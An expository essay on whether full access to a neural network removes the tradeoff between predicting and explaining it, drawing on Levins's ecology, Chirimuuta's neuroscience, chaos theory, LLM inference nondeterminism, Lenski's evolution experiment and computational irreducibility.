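# Does full access to a neural network remove the tradeoff between predicting it and explaining it?

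## The tradeoff between prediction and explanation, and why modellers face it

Scientists build models to predict what a system will do and to explain why it does it. With complicated systems such as ecosystems, the weather and the brain, they often have to choose between the model that predicts best, which is too intricate for anyone to follow, and one that people can follow but that predicts badly. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is also a complicated system, but its makers have complete access to it. They can read every number in it, copy it exactly, and run the copy to find out what the original would do. The question is whether this access removes the tradeoff or changes its form.

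In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read a string of ones and zeros and report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. Someone with a copy of one of these networks has every number that determines its behaviour and can run it on any string, but still has no explanation of how it keeps track of odd and even. Studying the other 29 would help little, because the number of internal units that carry this information differs between networks.

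### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small steps. Each step, or *unit*, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number, adds up the results and a stored constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common function leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. The stored numbers are the network's *weights*. The numbers that the units produce while the network processes a particular input are its *activations*, which change with the input while the weights stay the same. One execution of the whole calculation is a *forward pass*, or a run. The units between input and output are called *hidden units*, although anyone with the network's file can read them.

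Programmers choose how many units a network has and how they connect, but not the weights. A training program starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a great many times. The largest language model that He and colleagues examined has 7.6 billion weights. So a network can do its task well even though nobody designed or knows the method it uses.

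For strings of only two digits, the odd-or-even task is small enough to do by hand. Call the digits x and y, and let max(0, z) stand for the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Here is a network with two hidden units:

output = max(0, x + y) − 2 · max(0, x + y − 1)

For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 it gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is 1 exactly when the number of ones is odd. Here is another:

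output = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

The two networks give the same four outputs, so nobody could tell them apart by feeding in digits and looking at the answers, but they compute those outputs differently. The upper network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two. The lower network has one unit that responds to x without y and another that responds to y without x.

From here on, *prediction* means a statement of what a network will output, for one input or on average over many. *Explanation* means an account of why the network gives those outputs, in terms of its parts and what they do. A table of the four outputs predicts both toy networks perfectly but explains neither. The sentence about counting explains the upper network but is false of the lower one. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) describes much the same kind of explanation for real, larger networks, one that identifies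 which hidden units and pathways produce the output and how a change in the input travels to it.

The distinction is older than the current interest in neural networks. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) recounts that the statistician Leo Breiman contrasted modelling the process that generates the data with building an algorithm that predicts them, and that Galit Shmueli examined how explanation and prediction lead to different choices of variables, fitting and evaluation. According to He and colleagues, machine learning has a mature theory of how well a model predicts but no comparable theory of when an experiment establishes how a model computes.

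### Levins's argument about ecosystems

The ecologist Richard Levins made a classic argument that modellers face a tradeoff in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He asked how to model several species that interact, age and evolve at the same time in a changing environment. He called building a model that mirrors the whole system one to one the "naive, brute force approach". He guessed that such a model would need perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags, and hundreds of parameters, which are fixed numbers, such as birth rates, that someone has to measure before applying the equations to a real place.

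Levins saw three obstacles. First, there are too many parameters to measure, some are only vaguely defined, and many would each take a lifetime. Second, the equations cannot be solved on paper and exceed "the capacity of even good computers". Third, even if somebody solved them, the result would be a huge expression made of quotients of sums of products of parameters, which "would have no meaning for us".

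Meaning differs from the other two obstacles because a modeller who had measured every parameter and solved every equation would still have an answer too long to take in. Better instruments and faster machines help with measurement and computation in principle, but in practice the help has been limited. *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology* (2026) notes that, sixty years after Levins and despite dramatic improvements in technique, biological systems still have far more mechanistic detail than anyone can feasibly measure.

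The modeller therefore has to simplify. Levins held that nobody can maximise a model's generality, realism and precision all at once. A general model applies to many systems, a realistic one makes assumptions that match what happens in them, and a precise one gives exact results. He described how biologists of his day gave up one of these qualities to keep the other two. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few parameters that matter to one organism in the short term and got exact, testable predictions. Physicists who moved into ecology tended to give up realism. They left time lags, the animals' physiological state and the effect of crowding out of their predator-prey equations, and hoped the errors would cancel. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and their predictions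 were inequalities, for instance between tropical and temperate species.

Levins tied these three aims to the "overlapping but not identical goals" of understanding, predicting and modifying nature, so they don't correspond exactly to prediction and explanation. Still, a model of a single fish stock is mainly useful for forecasting that stock, while the inequalities help explain why a pattern occurs in many places.

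A model can sometimes explain more by including less. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, discusses an example that Motoo Kimura derived in 1968. Suppose that in a population of N organisms with two copies of each gene, mutations with no effect on survival arise at a rate u per copy. Each generation then brings 2Nu new mutations, and each has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading through the whole population. Such mutations therefore take over at the rate 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u, because the population size cancels out. Hardly any real mutation meets the assumptions exactly, but the derivation shows why population size makes no difference. Biologists also use the result as a baseline. Where real genes depart from it, natural selection is a likely cause.

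Levins called the general device behind such simplifications a *sufficient parameter*, a single higher-level quantity that stands in for many lower-level ones, as "fitness" stands in for all the physiological interactions of an organism's genes. His own example was the uncertainty of an environment. Variable weather, patchy habitat and scarce food can all push a species towards a broader way of life by making its environment uncertain. This is a good explanation, but the simplification that makes the system comprehensible also discards information. Someone who knows only that the environment is uncertain cannot tell whether the weather is variable, the habitat patchy or the food scarce, and a forecast for a particular species may depend on which.

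### Is the tradeoff necessary?

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Levins was wrong. He had not defined his terms, so they supplied definitions, which Plutynski quotes. A model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. It is precise if it gives point predictions. Now compare two equations for the growth of a population of size N:

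dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + αN²

The lower equation adds a term for the effect of crowding, which makes it more realistic. It is no less general than the upper equation, because it reduces to that equation when α is zero and so covers all the same cases.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, objected that zero is just another number in mathematics but not in biology. Biologists test whether α differs from zero because the answer decides between two views of the population. A model that covered every case by setting terms to zero would include many predators that never hunt and competitors that never compete. Adding terms also does not always improve a model. Some variables are very hard to measure, such as how medical bureaucracies react to an epidemic, and extra terms can make the outcome more sensitive to small errors. Detail can even reduce realism. A model can correctly represent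 plants' need for nutrients with a single variable, but if the modeller replaces that variable with zinc and magnesium, the model misrepresents plant growth because it leaves out nitrogen.

Levins's main reply was that his critics had attacked a claim he never made. He had said that nobody can *maximise* the three aims together, not that they can never *increase* together, which he thought absurd. He drew a diagram with one aim on each axis and the available models as a region between them. A poor model sits near the origin, and almost any change improves it on both aims. As it improves, it approaches the edge of the region, where it can gain on one axis only by losing on the other. If the region is a rectangle, this conflict does not arise, because the model at the far corner is best on both aims. Levins put the burden of proof on anyone who thought that the models of population biology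 form a rectangle.

Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, sorted out what the two sides were disagreeing about by separating three kinds of tradeoff:

- In a *strict* tradeoff, any gain in one quality brings a loss in the other. On a map of fixed paper size, a larger scale always means less ground covered.
- In an *increase* tradeoff, both qualities cannot rise together, though one may rise while the other stays put. Take the claim that a lake holds between 900 and 1,100 fish, and narrow it to between 950 and 1,050. The claim is now more precise. The number of existing lakes that fit it may stay the same or fall, but it cannot grow.
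- In a *Levins* tradeoff, both qualities may rise together for a while, but they cannot both reach their maximum. An ecologist with one summer for fieldwork can visit more ponds and also take more samples at each, until the days run out. After that, every extra pond costs samples.

The growth equations are evidence against a strict tradeoff between realism and generality, but not against a Levins tradeoff. The history of science also includes many improvements on two counts at once. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) plots models by simplicity and predictive power, and uses the path from Tycho Brahe's astronomy through Kepler's to Newton's as its example of progress towards both.

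Odenbaugh (2002), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, defends Levins's claim as a pragmatic one. On this reading, modellers must choose between aims because biological systems are complex and the people who study them have severe limitations. Orzack's *What, If Anything, Is "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology?"* still concludes that the claim lacks logical coherence and gives modellers no useful guidance. Orzack and Sober seem to be right about the logic, since nothing in the definitions of the three aims makes them conflict. The pragmatic reading doesn't require the definitions to conflict. But if the tradeoff comes from the limits of the people doing the modelling, it may shift or vanish for a system where those limits do not apply, which matters for neural networks.

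### Accuracy against intelligibility in neuroscience

Levins mentioned understandability as a further criterion for models but, by his own account, did not pursue it. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2020) described a direct tradeoff between understandability and predictive accuracy. She used a test of intelligibility from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who took the idea from physics. A model passes only if scientists can tell in qualitative terms how it will behave without doing the exact calculation, so an oracle that always gave the right answer but nothing else would fail.

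Her main example is the decoding of movement from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls it. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron fires most strongly for one preferred direction. It predicts the movement by adding up these directions, each weighted by how strongly its neuron is firing. If a "down" neuron fires hard and a "left" neuron moderately, the arm should go down and a little to the left, which a person can work out without a computer. The method also makes false assumptions, such as that the preferred directions are evenly spread. Later researchers trained a neural network to predict movements from recordings without these assumptions. Monkeys using it to control a cursor reached their targets faster than with a Kalman filter, a more refined decoder that still assumes a linear relation between firing and movement. But the researchers could not describe how the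 network's predictions depend on the firing of the neurons.

Chirimuuta found the same pattern in vision. Simple models predicted how neurons respond to dots and bars of light but failed on photographs and films. A network trained on 25 minutes of moving images predicted the responses of retinal cells to new images. Even a network trained only on visual noise did fairly well on natural scenes.

Chirimuuta attributes this to the brain itself. Its computations are complicated and nonlinear (their outputs are not proportional to their inputs), so an accurate model has to be complicated too. The simple models are easy to understand because they leave the complications out. She grants that researchers have made some progress in taking networks apart, but argues that learning to do so would not be enough. If someone wrote out the equation that a trained network computes, it would have far more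 terms than the older models, and a neuroscientist could not tell by looking at it what changing one term would do. This is the obstacle of meaning that Levins described, and it remains even when the equation has been solved.

She concludes that networks will stay *less* intelligible than hand-built models, not that they will stay unintelligible, and she accepts that elsewhere in science one model sometimes both predicts and explains. Her argument that this difference is permanent has a gap, because it assumes that the written-out equation is the best account we could get by taking a network apart. Levins's sufficient parameters suggest that there could be a short account in higher-level terms that leaves out most of the equation. Experiments would have to show whether such an account exists for a given network and how much accuracy it loses. Researchers in other fields describe a similar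 choice. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) puts the tension between prediction and understanding at the centre of the debate over large general-purpose models of the brain, and *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes interpretable models as more limited in the patterns they can fit.

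In Chirimuuta's cases the network is the model and the brain is the thing to understand. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, includes the complaint that researchers who could not understand the brain now cannot understand the model of it either. When the network itself is the thing to understand, Levins's obstacle of measurement seems to disappear, because every weight is already in the file. The obstacle of computation seems to disappear too, because a forward pass gives the output without anyone having to solve anything. The neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, whom Chirimuuta quotes, wrote in 2015 that researchers know every connection in an artificial network, the behaviour of every unit and the whole history of training, yet "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us". It is much less clear how far full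 access helps with the obstacle of meaning.

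## Four properties that separate networks from ecosystems and the weather

A network's makers seem to avoid Levins's obstacles of measurement and computation because networks have four properties that ecosystems lack. A network is deterministic, and its makers can observe all of it, copy it exactly, and rerun it with little effort. A system can have some of these properties without the others. Networks also have them less completely than people often assume, especially when a network runs on a company's servers or acts through websites and other tools.

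### Determinism

A system is *deterministic* if its complete current state and any outside input allow only one next state. In a random system, more than one next state is possible. A deterministic system can still be unpredictable, because a forecaster may not know its state precisely enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered by accident how much that precision matters.

Around 1960, Lorenz was running a simplified weather model with 12 variables on an early computer. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account of rerunning part of a simulation. He restarted the model with numbers from an earlier printout. An hour later it had simulated about two months, and the new weather looked nothing like the old. The cause was the printout, which gave only three decimal places while the computer worked with more. *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*,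 in Science News, gives the example of .506127, which the printout shortened to .506. The two simulations agreed at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days, until no resemblance remained in the second month.

The rounding error of 0.000127 in the example doubles 12 times in 48 days, which multiplies it by 4,096 and makes it about 0.52, as large as the original number. Each additional decimal place on the printout would have made the initial error roughly ten times smaller, but the error would have taken only about 13 days longer to grow that large.

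The model was deterministic. The American Physical Society points out that it produced the same weather every time it started from exactly the same numbers. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) showed that the problem extends beyond his 12-variable model. A system that stays within limits must eventually come back very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow nearly the same course as before and keep repeating itself. So if such a system never settles into repetition, small differences in it must grow. Lorenz concluded that any error in observing the present may make an acceptable forecast of the distant future impossible. He also noted that the statistics of turbulent flow are often regular even when the details are not, so someone who cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next year may still know how often it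 rains.

True randomness is a further handicap, even for a forecaster who knows everything else. Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, simulated an animal population with the *logistic map*, a standard equation for growth under crowding:

N(t+1) = r · N(t) · (1 − N(t)/K)

Here N(t) is the population at time t, r is the growth rate and K sets the scale at which crowding limits growth. With r = 3.7 the population is *chaotic*, meaning that, like Lorenz's weather, it never settles down and it magnifies small differences. At each step they also multiplied the population by a random factor that typically differed from 1 by half a percent. They then made forecasts using the true equation, the true r and K and the true starting population. After a few steps the forecasts no longer tracked the population, and from then on they were worse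 than guessing its average. If the population varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ, always guessing the average gives a typical error of σ. A forecast that no longer tracks the population also varies by σ, independently of the real population, so its typical error is √(σ² + σ²), or about 1.4σ.

A forward pass has no such random factor, so the same weights and input should always give the same output. Language models have one deliberate source of randomness. They write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Users can turn this off by setting the *temperature* to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token. Answers to the same prompt should then be identical, but they often differ.

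*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 paper from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured the effect on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The model answered the same request, to tell the user about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero, with up to 1,000 tokens per answer. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The model bases each new token on the ones before it, so a single different token can change everything after it, much as Lorenz's missing decimals did.

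The underlying cause is again rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1000 + 4 makes 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real networks use more digits but add far more numbers. Thinking Machines Lab got 102 different totals from the same eight numbers by shuffling their order. The differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence that the model completes with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another.

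Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of additions in a language model's forward pass changes between runs because of the *batch*, the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. The software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the answer to one user depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. A common explanation is instead that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most networks, has many processors working at once, which finish in an unpredictable order. But when the researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results agreed to the last bit. When they rewrote the software to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical. The fix made the system slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a speed test on a smaller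 model.

Hardware and software can change a network's output, as batch size can. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs at temperature zero differed across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one example where two runs diverged, rounding had swapped the two most probable tokens. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 almost eliminated the variation in the probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* also lists new driver versions and software updates as causes. So the weights alone do not quite determine a network's output. The weights, software, hardware and batch together do, and all of them must stay the same to reproduce an output to the last digit.

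### Full observability

A deterministic process produced the 80 answers about Feynman. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same answers. It looks random only to a user who cannot see the other requests. Ecologists have long had this difficulty. In *Noise, nonlinearity, and model-free prediction*, Munch (2018) describes how incomplete data lead people to treat nonrandom things as random. When he asks colleagues where the randomness in their models comes from, they tend to mention the weather. He finds this odd because weather forecasters use deterministic models.

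A system is *fully observable* if someone can read every quantity that affects what it does next, exactly and without disturbing it. The logistic map gives an idea of how much this is worth. Divide both sides of the equation by N(t):

N(t+1)/N(t) = r − (r/K) · N(t)

If we plot the growth from one count to the next against the size of the population, we get a straight line that starts at r and falls with slope r/K. Three successive counts give two points, which are enough to fix the line. So if the population follows the equation exactly, an ecologist with three perfect counts can work out r and K, and then calculate the population at any later time.

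Even fifty counts may not be enough if they are imperfect. Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, simulated populations so that they knew the right equation and parameters for each. They used four population models, including the logistic map with r = 3.7. To the logistic map they added counting errors of typically about 20%, as well as the half-percent randomness in growth. They then compared two ways of forecasting. For the mechanistic forecast, they used the correct equation and had to estimate only its parameters from the noisy counts. They did this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method that tries many parameter values, mostly ones that fit the data well.

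The rival method searched past counts for stretches that resembled the most recent ones, and forecast that the population would change as it had after those stretches. It used no equation for the population. This can work even when the ecologist has counted only one of several interacting species, because the others affect how that species' numbers rise and fall.

The model-free method gave the most accurate short-term forecasts, although it used a single series of counts from a system with several variables. Fitting the mechanistic model often gave parameters far from the true ones, which led to poor forecasts and wrong conclusions about the population. This is worse than the tradeoff that Levins described, because the mechanistic model was right, at least in outline, and still forecast less accurately than a method that used no model of the mechanism.

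Hartig and Dormann objected that the fault lay in how Perretti and colleagues had fitted the equation. They repeated the logistic case on 50 simulated data sets, each with 50 counts for fitting and 50 for testing. The standard method tended to choose too low a growth rate, at which the population would hold steady, and to attribute the fluctuations in the data to counting error. The reason is the factor of 1.4 above. Over a long series, the true chaotic equation's predictions drift away from the population and fit the data worse than a flat line through the average, so a method based on closeness to the data favours the flat line. The bias appeared as soon as the true growth rate was high enough for chaos.

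To fix this, Hartig and Dormann cut each series of 50 counts into ten stretches of five and fit each stretch from its own starting point. Five steps are too few for the true equation's predictions to drift far from the data. The estimates of r were almost unbiased, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with the true parameters. Their short-term forecasts were also more accurate than the model-free ones that Perretti and colleagues had published. Hartig and Dormann did not run the model-free methods, and they tested only the logistic map. They conjectured that the same fix would work for the other three models.

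Their objection looks right for the logistic map, where the data contained the information and a poor method failed to use it. But they also agreed that Perretti and colleagues were right to challenge the assumption that a more correct model must predict better. Outside a simulation, ecologists don't know the correct equation. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* gives the mismatch between the real system and the model as a second reason, besides unstable fitting, why model-free methods can predict better. According to *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, the most accurate model for some wild animal populations was to repeat the latest observation. The same review adds that mechanistic models would probably be preferable, other things being equal, because they should work better under new conditions.

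A downloaded network has no parameters left to estimate. A program can also record any activation during a run, without measurement error and without changing the output, which neuroscientists cannot do for every cell in a brain.

But this applies only to people who have the file. The companies behind the best-known commercial models do not publish the weights, so outsiders have *black-box access*, which means they can choose inputs and see outputs but must infer the rest, as an ecologist does from population counts. They may not even see the full input or know which version they are using, because the company may add hidden instructions to a request or replace the model with a newer one. The output also depends on which other requests are processed in the same batch. Even when developers publish the weights, many do not publish the training data, so a researcher can observe everything the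 network does now and still know little about how it came to be that way.

### Exact copying

Even complete knowledge of a system's present state would leave many questions open if the system could run only once. Suppose a fish stock collapses after a drought. To find out whether the drought caused the collapse, an ecologist would want to see what happened in the same lake without the drought. That isn't possible, and other lakes differ from this one in many ways, as does the same lake ten years earlier.

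*Exact replication* means building a second system that gives the same outputs as the original on every input. Biology comes closest to this with bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, in separate flasks, and his laboratory has kept them going by moving some of the bacteria to fresh flasks every day. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that the populations had passed 68,000 generations, and that a microbial population can be stored frozen indefinitely and used to restart the experiment. Researchers can therefore try out a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes Gould, who thought that evolution would take a radically different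 path each time.

Lenski's bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. The liquid around them also contains citrate, which they originally could not eat. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes how one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat it after about 15 years. After 30 years it was still the only one. The change may have needed one very rare mutation, which could have occurred in any of the populations at any time. Or it may have needed earlier mutations that made it possible, in which case this population had become different from the others long before anyone could see it.

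The population's history could not settle the matter on its own, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski replayed it from samples frozen at different generations. If a single rare mutation were enough, early and late samples should have had the same chance of evolving the ability again. They reported in 2008 that it evolved again mainly from the later samples, which suggests that the bacteria had first picked up mutations that made it possible. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* calls the case a well-characterised example of *historical contingency*, which means that how a population can adapt depends on what has happened to it before.

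In the same population, the citrate eaters and a group that could not eat citrate lived side by side for more than 10,000 generations before the second group died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) also used frozen samples to investigate this extinction, in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*. A group that is bound to lose the competition should die out in replay after replay, so if it survives, something unusual probably happened the first time.

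Bacteria can be copied by freezing them, but their evolution is not deterministic. A restarted population begins with nearly the same genes as the original, and then new mutations arise by chance, so the replays diverge. The researchers therefore had to restart the population many times and compare how often citrate eating evolved. They could learn how likely an event was from a given starting point, but not which cell would mutate or when.

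A network can be copied exactly, because its weights are a file, and it can also be deterministic. *Rising Above Chaotic Likelihoods* (2014), a paper on the statistics of chaos, uses the term *perfect model scenario* for the case where the system and the model are identical. The paper's system is the logistic map on a computer, and according to a footnote, using the same computer and code throughout avoids trouble with rounding. The perfect model scenario is a thought experiment for an ecologist or a meteorologist, but it is the normal situation for someone who has downloaded a network and controls the software and hardware.

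A copy can also start partway through a run. A researcher could save the state of the Qwen model after the 102nd token about Feynman, make two copies, and put "Queens, New York" into one and "New York City" into the other. If the arithmetic were held fixed, any difference in the rest of the two answers would come only from that choice, whereas biologists cannot hold everything else fixed when they change one thing.

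The limits appear when the network is part of a larger system. An *agent* is a network that a program allows to act, for instance by browsing websites, running code or sending messages. Someone with the weights can copy the network and the text it has read so far, but not the people it is writing to or the websites it visits. If an agent buys the last seat on a flight and we run a copy an hour later, the seat is gone, and the copy may act quite differently even though the network hasn't changed. We could record everything the agent received and replay it to the copy, which works as long as the copy does exactly what the original did. But we often rerun an agent to change something and see what it does instead, and if the copy visits a page the original never visited, that page won't be in the recording. Developers can build imitation websites and simulated users to supply what is missing,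 but the results then depend on how good the imitations are.

### Cheap rerunning

A copy of a system is of little use if it takes too long to run. Lenski's populations went through their 68,000 generations in about three decades, or roughly six a day, and a replay would be no faster. Restarting the experiment from its first day and waiting for something like the citrate eaters to appear might take another 15 years, and they might not appear even then. The atmosphere cannot be rerun at all. Lorenz could make his discovery because he was studying a model of the weather, which simulated two months during his coffee break.

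Whether it is practical to run a network enough times depends on how many runs the question needs. Of the 1,000 answers about Feynman, 8 (0.8%) gave his birthplace as "New York City". With only 50 runs, the researchers would probably have missed that wording, since the chance of it not appearing in any of them is 0.992^50, or about 67%. Someone looking for a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in a million runs needs millions of runs.

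Running an ordinary language model now costs very little. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights wrote 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds on a single GPU. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, all 1,000 replies cost about 2 cents, or about 3.5 cents in the slower mode that keeps the answers identical from run to run.

The Feynman experiment on the large model produced ten times as many tokens. The model has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion of them for each token, which still takes almost three times as much arithmetic per token as the small model. If cost rises in proportion to arithmetic, the whole experiment would cost about 60 cents. This estimate is rough and probably low, since a model of that size has to be spread over several GPUs. Even if the true cost is ten times higher, 1,000 long answers from the large model would cost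 about $6.

Agents can be far more expensive to rerun. An agent that works on a task for a day produces a lot of text, and each rerun takes about another day. Running many copies at once saves time but not money. If the task involves real customers, the agent's owner may be unwilling to repeat it.

Training takes even more computing power. Researchers could train 30 networks on the odd-or-even task because the networks were tiny. A training run for one of the largest models uses an enormous number of chips for weeks or months, and developers rarely do it twice. Anyone with the weights can run a finished network thousands of times to see what it does, but finding out whether a different *training seed* (the random starting point and data order of a run) would have led to the same behaviour requires training the network again. For the largest models, there is usually only one run to study,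 much as Lenski would have had only one population in which to study citrate eating if he had started with one flask instead of twelve. Developers often save a network at intervals during training, and training can resume from any of these saved versions, just as the bacteria could be regrown from frozen samples. But in both cases, a replay from an early stage takes nearly as long as the original.

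The table compares five systems on the four properties. A hosted agent runs on a company's servers and interacts with real users and websites.

| System | Determinism | Full observability | Exact copying | Cheap rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem | Ecologists usually model it as partly random | No: they measure a few quantities, with errors | No | No |
| Atmosphere | Forecasters model it as deterministic, but small errors grow quickly | No: instruments cover it unevenly and imprecisely | No, though a computer model of it can be copied | No, though a computer model of it can be rerun |
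| Frozen bacteria | No: new mutations arise by chance | In part: biologists can read genes from samples, but cannot follow every cell | Nearly: a restart begins with almost the same genes | No: about six generations a day in Lenski's experiment |
| Downloadable network | Yes, with the same software, hardware and batch size, and no random choice of tokens | Yes for weights and activations, often no for training data | Yes | Yes for a run, no for training a large model |
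| Hosted agent | Not as far as a user can tell | Outsiders cannot see the weights; the company can, but not all that affects the users and websites | The company can copy the network, but not the users and websites | Sometimes: long tasks cost more, and real events do not repeat |

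## The argument that a perfect copy dissolves the tradeoff

Exact copying seems to offer a quick way out of the choice that Levins and Chirimuuta described. The argument has four steps:

1. A copy of a network predicts the network's outputs without error.
2. Anyone who has the weights can make a copy.
3. So a model that explains the network does not also have to predict it.
4. So researchers can look for the best explanation alone, and they trade nothing for it.

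The argument requires a perfect copy, which nobody can make of a lake. Its claims about copying are true for a downloaded network run on fixed software and hardware. But a copy predicts less than the argument needs, and an explanation that doesn't have to predict has its own problems.

### What a copy can predict

Running a copy of a network shows what the network will do on a given input. People who rely on a network usually have other questions. A hospital that uses one to read scans wants to know how often it will miss a tumour and on which scans, and it can't learn either by running the copy on a single scan.

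If there are few possible inputs, someone can run the copy on all of them. The odd-or-even task with two digits takes four runs. With 100 digits there are 2^100 possible strings, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, with so many inputs, any account that only describes behaviour must either leave out large parts of the input space or lump many inputs together. Lumping them together assumes that the network treats them alike, and the copy gives no reason to believe that about inputs nobody has tried.

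Testing a network on a thousand randomly chosen scans supports an estimate of how often it fails on scans of the same kind. *AI and World Models* (2026) therefore goes too far, at least for random testing, in claiming that a network which passes a test case has passed that case "and nothing more". Such tests do reveal little about very rare failures or about scans from a new type of machine. Sometimes an average can be calculated from the weights without running the network on samples. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more carefully that although mathematics and code specify a network completely, theory often cannot predict when it will stay reliable.

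Predicting an output with the copy also requires having the input in advance. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will give someone dangerous advice next month doesn't have next month's messages to run through the copy, and can only guess what they will be like.

Running the copy takes as much arithmetic as the run it predicts. Lorenz's computer could run ahead of the real weather because his model left out nearly everything in the atmosphere. A copied network leaves out nothing, so it runs no faster than the original on the same hardware. Its owner can still rehearse a run on the copy while holding the original back, which is useful when the original is about to do something irreversible.

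Outsiders without the weights can't copy a network, and neither can its developer until training ends. The developer has to decide before then whether a larger network is worth the money. At that stage it can use *scaling laws*, which *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes as regularities in how a network's average error falls as its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it grows. These regularities have held over many orders of magnitude, so developers can extrapolate to networks that nobody has built yet. The laws predict the average error, but not what the network will get wrong.

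The copy gives perfect predictions for individual inputs that someone already has. For anything else, people need a simplified model, and they again have to choose what it leaves out.

### Is there a shortcut?

The amount of computation needed to run a copy would matter less if a shortcut gave the same answer, as it does for some systems. An astronomer who wants to know where an idealised planet will be in a thousand years can put the date into a formula, without tracing the planet's path until then. Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many systems allow no such shortcut. He calls a system *computationally irreducible* if finding out what it will do always takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself takes.

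Wolfram's main examples are *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update together. A cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a new colour, black or white, to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255.

Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, so every black stretch loses one cell at each end per step. We therefore know, without running the rule, that a stretch of 1,001 black cells with white on both sides will be gone after 501 steps. Rule 110, by contrast, produces patterns that move and collide. With the right starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so it is called *universal*.

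A universal system can imitate any other system, including any machine built to predict it faster than it runs. If such a machine always succeeded, it would also have to outrun the system's imitation of it. Wolfram therefore concludes that "nothing can systematically outrun the universal system". This rules out a shortcut that works for every starting row, but not shortcuts in particular cases.

The obstacle Lorenz found was imperfect knowledge of the present state. Irreducibility is a different obstacle, because someone who knows an irreducible system's rule and state perfectly still has to carry out the whole computation to learn the outcome. Full access to a network therefore removes the first obstacle but might leave the second. Wolfram notes that a formula for the outcome always exists in principle, but it is a shortcut only if it is simple and easy to evaluate. The giant equation that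 Chirimuuta imagined someone writing out for a trained network would not meet either condition.

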